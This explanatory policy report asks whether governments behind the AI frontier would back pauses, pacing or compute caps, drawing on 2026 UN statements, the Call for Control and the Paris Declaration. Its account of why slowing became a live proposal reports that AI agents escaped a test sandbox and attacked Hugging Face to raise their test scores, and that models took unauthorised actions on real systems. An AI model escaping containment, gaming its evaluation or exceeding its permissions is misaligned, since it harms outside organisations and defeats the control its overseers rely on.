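# Would states behind the AI frontier support limits on advanced AI?

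## Who is behind the AI frontier, and why is slowing it under discussion?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. States elsewhere that face the danger from these systems but don't control them have a reason to want limits on their development, though states that hope to catch up have a reason to fear those limits, which could keep them behind.

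Often one government has both reasons. About 190 states are behind the frontier in this sense, and the danger reaches them whether or not they have an AI industry. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities and computing capacity, includes a small example from October 2026. The group's researchers gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox users in Montevideo run the same browser as those in California, so such attacks could affect them too.

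### How concentrated frontier AI is

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. In its list from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152. The names on the list change every few months, but they still come from the United States and China. Poleg charted the computation behind the notable models in Epoch's database up to August 2026 and found that these two countries account for nearly all of it.

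Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, which means its developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough chips can run and modify it. For a government without a leading developer, such models are the most advanced AI that no foreign company can switch off. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in an October 2025 estimate. The lag is longer in some fields. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute found one of four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

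Being behind can still matter even if the gap is only a few months. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them at any time, and a downloaded model is of little use without chips to run it.

The concentration is greatest in chips. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022). All the states behind the frontier together therefore have, very roughly, the equivalent of three million H100s. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

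Even the 18% overstates what these states control, because a chip in a Malaysian or Irish data centre may belong to an American company. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Manufacturing is the exception, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

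The United States and China are both at the AI frontier, but the United States is well ahead. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, and China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, Epoch AI estimates. China still counts as one of the countries building frontier AI because its companies' models are months rather than years behind the best.

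Forecasters also don't expect the rest of the world to gain much ground soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe at around 5% of world capacity in 2031 and all other countries outside the United States and China at around 11%. The total, around 16%, is slightly below the present share, but the estimates for the present and for 2031 use different methods, so the difference means little.

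### Three groups of states

The states behind the frontier can be sorted into three groups by what they could build and what they could buy.

Near-frontier states, such as France (home of the company Mistral), South Korea, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, fund or host the training of their own large models. The term "near-frontier" overstates how close they are. Epoch AI found that by May 2025 Germany, Japan and France, once among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal roles in AI computing. Britain is hard to classify because Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but Epoch AI lists the company's models under the United States, where its owner is based.

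Wealthy adopters have the money, electricity and skilled users to use AI widely, but they have no developer that competes with the leaders. Norway, Ireland and New Zealand are examples. Some governments in this group fund small models in a national language, which costs much less than training a rival to GPT or Claude.

The largest group is poorer states with little computing capacity, such as Kenya, Bolivia and Bangladesh. Their people can use a chatbot on a phone, but their universities and ministries could not train a large model and would struggle to run one for a whole population.

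Some states do not fit neatly into one group. India's income per head is that of a poorer state, but its government pays to train Indian models, so for most purposes it belongs with the near-frontier states.

### What a pause, pacing and a compute cap restrict

Three kinds of limit come up in the debate, and they restrict different things.

A pause is an agreed halt to building more capable AI systems, either for a fixed time or until conditions are met. A 2023 open letter called for a fixed-time pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a conditional pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model failed, its developer would stop the work in question and the others would stop related work. They would resume once they understood the capability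 and had adequate precautions in place.

Pacing means that developers keep training models but take longer over each step so that safety work can keep up. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin traces the preference for pacing to a fatalism within the industry. In this view, somebody will eventually invent the technology, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the most anyone can do is slow progress somewhat.

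A compute cap is a legal ceiling on the computation that goes into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training consists of a vast number of these steps, and one can estimate the total from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

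An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. If developers achieve 40% of that, 20,000 H100s perform about 8 × 10^18 operations per second. The last column of the table applies this rate to four models whose training computation Epoch AI has estimated.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training FLOP | Capability score | Time on 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | 1 month |
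| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | 2 years |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | 3 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | 8 days |

Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but the differences are large enough to hold even if the estimates are well off. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would have ruled out Grok 4 and allowed the other three. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 half a year later, with less than a fiftieth of the computation. A compute cap therefore limits one ingredient of capability, and developers who find better methods can keep improving their models under it. A cap also constrains only those with enough chips to reach it, and few states behind the frontier are close.

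### How slowing down became a live proposal

For three years after the 2023 letter, support for slowing AI came mostly from campaigners and academics. In 2026 AI companies took up the idea. The Decoder reported that in June Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Anthropic had called for the option of a pause a few days earlier.

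OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get a better score on the test. The first steps towards the breach date from May, and the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Altman said that the company had paused its model training in response, and then told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

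Other developers looked through their own records. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, and published them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had deliberately switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests, and a faulty configuration at an outside contractor let the models reach the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The incidents did little damage, but they mattered because the agents had chosen their targets themselves.

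On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They did not mention the break-in. They argued that AI may soon automate AI research, so that progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, while no company or country dares to slow down alone. They asked the US government only to back work between countries on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They wanted a way to slow down if it becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) also reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and signing was not a call for a slowdown in July 2026. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence,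 added a personal comment: "This works only if it is done internationally".

By September, some of the same people wanted the slowdown itself. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) quotes an essay in which Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reports that he also asked governments to prioritize coordinating future development. Altman was more guarded at that point. He called caution "extremely warranted" in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), which falls short of calling for a slowdown.

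The most detailed proposal came on the weekend of 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development since the summer, and a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. Amodei thought that even one or two extra years, if researchers used them well, would greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

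1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

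According to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei within a day. Agreeing took little effort, though, and each company still fears that a rival will overtake it if it holds back. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was then winning the race and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

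Anthropic has since accepted delays to its own work in support of its position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI systems, but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

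Governments behind the frontier did not help draft these proposals, and some of the wording is bound to worry those that hope to catch up. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". The November essay adds that Washington should keep its export controls while it talks to China. By then, other governments had begun to speak for themselves. Norway and Finland had launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations on 21 September.

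## What have governments behind the frontier said about slowing AI?

Few governments behind the frontier have said directly whether AI should be slowed. The best-known joint statement, the September 2026 Call, proposes neither a pause nor a compute cap, and most leaders who mentioned AI at the United Nations that month talked about who writes the rules and who gets the benefits. Pakistan came closest to a clear answer. Its foreign minister took the idea of pacing AI seriously but objected to a few powers setting the pace for everyone else.

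### The September 2026 Call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call on 21 September, and Støre recruited at least one signatory by text message. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canada's Mark Carney replied within ten minutes that his country would join. Carney was already discussing AI rules with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, so he may have needed little persuading. Still, a government can agree that quickly only if the text commits it to very little.

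The President of the Republic of Finland published the text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It opens with the promise of AI and then turns to the recent break-ins by AI systems. Three requests follow:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
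2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also see to it that no part of the world lacks scientific expertise or evaluations it can trust.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

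Nothing in the text would stop a company from training a larger model. The third request is the closest to a limit, but the text sets no threshold and leaves open whether the states would agree to a halt or do nothing once they met. The reference to verification could matter more in the long run, because no government would trust a pause or a compute cap that nobody can check.

The first request is firmer, since testing can delay a release. But the leaders address it to companies, and only legislators can make a test mandatory. The second request is the most useful to a small state. Moldova, for example, has little chance of examining a frontier model by itself and would have to rely on someone else's evaluation.

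The signatories also want tighter oversight not to widen "the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The clause is about using AI and does not mention building it. If every Kenyan clinic could run an American model cheaply, the gap in benefits would shrink, but Kenya would be no closer to having its own AI developer. The text names no fund or programme to provide even that kind of access.

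Twenty-two leaders signed, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, the Netherlands, Germany, Ireland, Spain and Moldova. The other nine are Canada, Australia, Singapore, Bahrain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa. Together the 20 countries have about half a billion people, roughly 6% of the world's population.

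Most of the signatories are wealthy adopters. Of the near-frontier states France, South Korea, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, only the Emirates signed at the launch. That fits the idea that governments with a stake in building AI are more careful about endorsing controls on it, but a missing signature is weak evidence of a government's position. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* (2026) put France's missing signature in its headline, yet Macron's government had urged the Security Council to take up AI that week.

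One more country may have joined within a day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries besides the Commission when the Dutch government published the Call on 22 September. The Finnish page lists the 22 original names and includes an invitation to leaders of other countries. Stanciuc named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the important absentees. Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Mexico and South Korea did not sign at launch either, so most of the world's most populous countries were missing.

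### What the United States and China told the UN

President Trump responded the next day, 22 September, in the General Debate (the UN General Assembly's annual round of leaders' speeches), where he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face called for international cooperation at a Security Council briefing on AI. The United States again rejected international controls there. Its representative described the country as the leader in frontier superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

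China's representative, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position at the same meeting. Fu warned against great powers using their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony", and called for more open-source cooperation and for public oversight of technology companies. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) noted that China does not oppose international oversight as long as it takes place within the UN.

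China's government also has something to lose from a limit. But Fu talked about AI the way states behind the frontier do, and the reported remarks do not commit China to training smaller models or to training them later. Oversight through the UN would also give China a large say in the terms. For the governments of countries like Pakistan or Kenya, the practical difference is that China offers them a part in a discussion that the United States does not want to hold.

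The American refusal also matters for interpreting other governments' speeches. A limit that the leading AI power rejected was not going to take effect in 2026, so other governments could praise or condemn restraint without expecting to face the consequences soon.

Some officials used the vocabulary of the AI companies. Aguirre reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in a farewell address to the assembled leaders, and that Macron and Stubb pressed for stronger controls the same day. Zeff and colleagues report that Carney has proposed a global body for "technology stability" that would help to set norms and constraints. "Constraints" is a stronger word than any in the Call, but it is much less specific than a compute limit in FLOP.

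### What other governments wanted, and why

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven governments outside the Western AI powers and China, and *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (IANS, 2026) covers several more. Few of the speakers took a position on slowing frontier AI. Their reasons for caution differ, and so would the kinds of limits they might accept.

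**An entrenched hierarchy.** Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, made the most developed argument of this kind at the Security Council briefing. He wanted humans to stay in control of AI at every stage, with limits on "the speed and nature" of its future capabilities, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). That is more than the signatories of the Call asked for. But he also warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that if a few set the pace of the frontier while restrictions hold the others back, existing divides will grow and a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion.

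The argument is about who decides, and it does not rule out an agreement. Dar wanted open UN forums with universal participation, because everyone bears the risks of uncontrolled AI. A pause negotiated in the General Assembly might satisfy that demand, but one that Washington and Beijing agreed between themselves and then presented to the rest of the world would not. Pakistan has also hedged by becoming a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative.

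Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI will affect every state, so it needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". John Briceño of Belize worried that poorly governed AI would leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules from elsewhere. He also thought that national laws could not cope with a technology that crosses every border. So he saw the risk of dependence as a reason for international rules, as long as developing countries helped write them.

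In a speech, Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, objected to the Global South becoming a mere "destination for data centres" while others make the decisions. Malaysia already hosts many data centres, which need water, electricity and land, and Hasan did not want developing countries to supply these resources while the main profits go abroad. He acknowledged enormous risks as well as benefits, but took no position on whether the companies that own the data centres should slow down.

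Even Germany, a rich signatory of the Call, shares part of this worry. Its foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, pointed out that companies in only two large countries hold most AI patents, and he proposed common safety requirements for the most capable models. Germany and Pakistan are both responding to the same concentration of power, but Germany sees it as a reason to regulate those who hold it, while Pakistan fears how they would use the regulation.

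**Development first.** Other governments worried less about who would control a slowdown than about how little access to AI they have so far. Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh did not want the digital divide to become an AI divide, and asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, used almost the same words and backed a proposed capacity-building fund. Cameroon tied access to technology to reform of the international financial system. These requests hardly touch on safety rules, and a government that wants cheaper access to existing models could probably accept a delay in developing new ones.

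Two African governments also spoke to the assembly about the minerals they supply. Suminwa linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that Africa must have a stake in the rules, and connected this with processing more of its minerals on the continent. South Africa had signed the Call three days earlier, so at least one government saw no conflict between supporting controls and bargaining over its share.

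Nigeria was much less receptive to warnings about AI's dangers. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima told the General Assembly on behalf of President Bola Tinubu. Shettima granted that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed what it could do for health care, schools and farming. He rejected putting risk first, but it is unclear from the speech whether Nigeria would reject a cap that only the largest American and Chinese developers could reach.

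India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, claimed "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including by developing its own models in line with its own priorities. A limit could most easily fail over sovereignty, because even a fair procedure would not answer that objection. A uniform cap far above the size of Indian training runs would not infringe the right for some years, but a two-tier rule would do so immediately. India has already rejected one such rule by never joining the NPT.

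Jaishankar did not attack pacing in these remarks, and warned that the misuse of AI was sharpening bias. Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026) reported that the minister also said in a meeting with Global South governments that AI must not create new divides. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) thought that India was more immediately concerned with using AI more widely and managing the consequences than with slowing a frontier it has not reached. If they are right, India's reticence may owe more to other priorities than to hostility.

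Argentina's president, Javier Milei, would object to a limit on AI no matter who wrote it. He thinks a government that controls AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". Giving Argentina a say in the rules or cheaper computing would not answer this objection. Argentina promised not to regulate in advance, to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents and to offer tax incentives. Limiting liability could also harm people in neighbouring countries, for example by leaving victims with less to claim if an agent run from Buenos Aires damaged a hospital's systems in Uruguay.

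These grounds overlap. Nigeria's speech combined a development argument with irritation at regulators, and Malaysia wants both a fairer division of gains and a voice in decisions. Distinguishing the grounds is still useful because a concession that addresses one may not address another. For instance, votes in a UN body would help with Barbados's demand but would not provide Bangladesh with chips.

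Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, warned against both too much and too little regulation, so Liberia does not fit under any of these headings. He also said the Security Council should not wait for a collapse before building collective defences. Singapore took a similar position, asking for investment in science, infrastructure and skills as well as safeguards that keep people in control.

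South Korea and Japan did not address slowing AI. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society" and a hub to share the benefits of AI. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international principles and a code of conduct that Japan and other governments had already launched, and offered to host an AI summit. Saudi Arabia presented its network of training centres and an AI ethics centre in Riyadh, according to IANS.

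Brazil co-signed a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform that week, which Jahangir and Hendrix describe as not specifically an AI initiative. Their collection has no statement from Indonesia. Both countries belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies whose leaders had adopted their own declaration in New Delhi earlier that month. That BRICS declaration is the closest either country came to a common position on AI.

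### The BRICS declaration

Besides China, BRICS includes India, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. In New Delhi the leaders called for access to AI, safety and security, and international cooperation, particularly for the Global South. They also promised digital skills and a workforce ready for the future. Their declaration recognises AI's risks but sets no limits on frontier development, according to the columnist Mithun MK (2026) in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*.

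The omission is weak evidence of what the BRICS governments think about slowing AI. Amodei's essay on pacing appeared on the weekend of 12 September, and the BRICS leaders had left by 14 September, so they could hardly have drafted a reply to it. However, they had known about the Hugging Face break-in since July, and they also knew about the AI employees' appeal for a way to slow down. A text that China, India and Brazil must all accept also tends to leave out anything that one of them objects to. South Africa and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call about a week later, which suggests that the omission in New Delhi did not commit any government to opposing controls.

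At the summit Xi Jinping proposed that the members cooperate on open-source AI and large language models. MK, a columnist, argued that India should seek a temporary and verifiable pacing agreement with the United States and China, with outside inspectors and a fixed review date, and pair it with wider access and public computing. Otherwise, MK wrote, a pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". MK complains that the Indian government has never publicly argued that some technical progress may need to slow. But the column shows that fear of a frozen hierarchy can lead to support for a conditional pause, as it did for Pakistan's foreign minister.

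### From the Paris Declaration to December

The main development after September was a declaration on AI safety and security, which leaders and company heads signed in Paris on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, as did France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not on the list.

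France, Japan and Britain had all stayed out of the Call, but in Paris they signed a text that names it among the efforts that "have laid the groundwork" for cooperation. At least 24 states behind the frontier, about one in eight, have supported one or both documents. India, South Korea, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria signed neither at the time. Only five of the Call's original 20 countries signed the Paris text, but that is probably more because of who was invited or came than because governments such as Germany's or Australia's had second thoughts.

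The signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings and share warnings about serious incidents. Governments recognised that the law should define who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. This matters to states that use foreign models. Developers committed to mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use.

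The declaration mentions "pauses" as an example of what such a mechanism might do, but it means a company interrupting its own system, not an agreed halt to building more capable AI. Its careful wording on open-weight models should reassure states that depend on them. Developers acknowledge the danger of people stripping out a model's safeguards, but want to address it while keeping the benefits of open release.

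The Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, has six states and lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the matters that need urgent results. The Dutch copy of 10 November has nine states and adds verification to the list. This addition points towards a firmer position, though it does not create an inspectorate.

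The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Some of the wording supports this criticism. On reporting incidents, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which does not commit them to creating one.

The same governments kept working to catch up. Three days after Paris, Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate more closely on computing capacity, defence, AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 3 December, less than a month after signing a safety declaration with OpenAI and Anthropic, Macron urged Europe to speed up its AI investment in the face of the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Emmanuel Macron appelle l’Europe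 à accélérer ses investissements dans l’IA* (2026). Catching up and supporting controls are compatible as long as the controls consist of testing and reporting, but a compute cap low enough to bind Mistral would force a choice between them.

### The positions side by side

In the table, a "limit" is any obligation on frontier developers, even one that only requires them to submit to testing before release. If the table covered only a pause or a compute cap, almost every entry in the last column would be "silent". Pakistan is the nearest to an exception among supporters.

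| State | What it asked for | Its reason | Position on limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway and Finland | Mandatory testing, common standards, perhaps a new institution | Development may outpace control of the risks | Back them |
| Germany | Common safety requirements for the most capable models | Two countries dominate AI and institutions are too slow | Backs them |
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI | A common legal framework is overdue | Backs them |
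| France, Japan and the United Kingdom | Compliance with safety standards and independent evaluation, under the Paris Declaration | No state or company can manage the risks alone | Back them |
| South Africa | A stake for Africa in the rules | Africa supplies critical minerals | Backs them on conditions |
| Pakistan | Human control over the speed of AI, decided in UN forums open to all | Everyone bears the risks, but restrictions could exclude the rest | Backs them on conditions |
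| Barbados | Rules that every state can help to shape | AI will affect every state | Backs them on conditions |
| India | Freedom for each nation to develop its own models | National goals and priorities | Silent |
| Malaysia | A partnership in innovation | Host countries carry costs while others profit | Silent |
| DR Congo | A capacity-building fund and a UN dialogue | The digital divide could become an "intelligence divide" | Silent |
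| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access | The digital divide could become an AI divide | Silent |
| South Korea | A global AI hub | No country should miss the basic benefits | Silent |
| Saudi Arabia | A network of capacity-building centres | Wants to build up skills internationally | Silent |
| Brazil and Indonesia | Access, safety and cooperation, through BRICS | The needs of the Global South | Silent |
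| Nigeria | Freedom to use AI for development | Gains in health, education and farming | Resists them |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance, limited liability | Governments should not restrict what people create | Resists them |

Some of these entries are close calls. Türkiye and South Africa signed the Call, but South Africa is listed as a conditional supporter because its foreign minister attached a demand for African influence. India is listed as "silent" because Jaishankar took no position on frontier limits in the reported remarks, although India claims a right to build its own models and would probably oppose a cap that applied to them. Nigeria objected to the spirit of the safety debate but did not reject any particular rule.

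### How much the statements are worth

Signing the Call places almost no burden on most governments, because the companies that would have to test their models are American or Chinese. Iceland and Latvia, for example, asked for obligations that would apply to hardly any of their own firms. The signatories may well want testing all the same. Australia, which also signed, disclosed that same week that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of its government systems and that it had learned of the hack only months later, The News International reported. That gives it good reason to want testing. But a government's wish to have foreign products tested is weak evidence that it would accept a limit on its own use of AI or on what its own companies may build.

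The French, Canadian and Japanese signatures in Paris are somewhat more significant, because these countries have developers that would have to comply with the standards. But national authorities establish or recognise those standards, so each government still controls how strict they are.

A government could do more without waiting for Washington. Aguirre asked every country to license AI companies and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Aguirre also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. Any state could legally take the first two measures, though a small country that excluded OpenAI might hurt itself more than the company. The Call contains none of these measures. Its signatories asked companies and the UN to act, and promised few measures that they could take alone.

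The objections were just as easy to make. No one has yet asked Nigeria, Argentina or India to accept a binding numerical cap with a review date and something in return. Milei could denounce preemptive regulation, and Shettima paranoia, without turning down an actual offer. Dar also did not have to say what Pakistan would do if Washington and Beijing agreed on a pace without it.

For these reasons, the statements are better evidence of what governments would bargain over than of how they would vote. Dar and Mottley asked for a part in the decision, Rahman and Suminwa asked for access to the technology, and none of them had much to gain by inventing those demands. The table is least reliable for governments that did not mention slowing AI. A foreign minister with a few minutes to speak may leave it out because the government opposes it, has not thought about it, or has a more urgent subject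 to raise, such as a war.

Governments could make more specific proposals in 2027. The UN will hold its second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York on 3 and 4 May, and Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to secure a single set of global principles and standards. The G20 includes Argentina, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Korea, as well as the United States and China.

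## Would a freeze help or harm a state that is behind?

A freeze, meaning any pause or cap that stops the frontier from advancing, would help a state that is behind if it made catastrophe less likely and still let that state catch up. It could harm that state if it kept every state in its current position. Few of the speeches at the United Nations distinguished between these two kinds of limit.

### The case for restraint

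A catastrophe caused by AI would not stop at the borders of the country that built the system. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with invented percentages for two rivals. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first builds superintelligence, 60% if the second does, and 10% if both hold back. Each rival has to weigh the extra risk of rushing against the prospect of a world order on its own terms. If both held back, Chile's risk in the example would also fall by 40 or 50 percentage points, but Chile would not be giving up a chance to set the world order. Any state that cannot win the race therefore has one less reason to want it.

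Such a state also has no say in how advanced AI is developed. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a summary of the paper "Modelling the Geopolitics of AI", describes three ways a race to superintelligence could end. One side could gain a decisive advantage, humans could permanently lose control of AI, or a lagging state could attack the leader before it is too late and start a major war. Middle powers have little chance of competing and cannot force the superpowers to stop, so they would face any of these outcomes without having chosen it.

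The paper calls one of their remaining options the "Vassal's Wager", in which a weaker state allies with one superpower and hopes that it wins. For the wager to succeed, the patron must build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a ruinous war. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the patron violated its sovereignty. Suppose a government gives its patron a 60% chance of finishing first, an 80% chance of keeping control and a 90% chance of avoiding war. If the three are independent, the chance of all three is only 43%, and that doesn't account for the risk that the patron violates the ally's sovereignty.

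Alliance can be a sensible choice in the meantime. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) presents the United Arab Emirates as a success, calling it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Its government gave up hopes of full technological independence and got privileged access to American AI in return. But the Emirates had capital, energy and a useful location to bargain with, and a patron with superintelligence might no longer need them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that states also find it increasingly difficult to stay non-aligned, because trade, technology and finance tie them into the same global networks.

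The winner might not need force to dominate. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers what happens if AI lets economies turn output directly into more labour, so that larger economies grow faster. Under the article's growth equation, if a leader starts with an output of 100 and a follower with 60, the follower has reached only 86 by the time the leader reaches 200. The equation leaves out trade and the copying of technology, and Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. It tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.

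Carlsmith thinks that even governments that do not worry about losing control of AI might join a freeze to keep any one nation from seeking military supremacy.

But some states have other ways to protect themselves. In a newsletter, Forethought advises democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to secure access to American models by hosting data centres, buying stakes in the leading companies and keeping China available as an alternative supplier. It also says they should demand a pause if the United States is heading for total dominance, though Washington may refuse and a pause would only buy time. A treaty is therefore worth more to Kenya, which has no chip industry to bargain with, than to the Netherlands, where ASML makes machines that every leading chip factory needs.

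### The case against

The most obvious harm from a freeze is lost growth. Britain's income per head was roughly five times Mali's in 1800 and is roughly 25 times Mali's today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*. The Industrial Revolution eventually benefited the whole world, but so slowly that the gap is still far wider than it was before. A government that fears falling further behind again has reason to be suspicious of a freeze.

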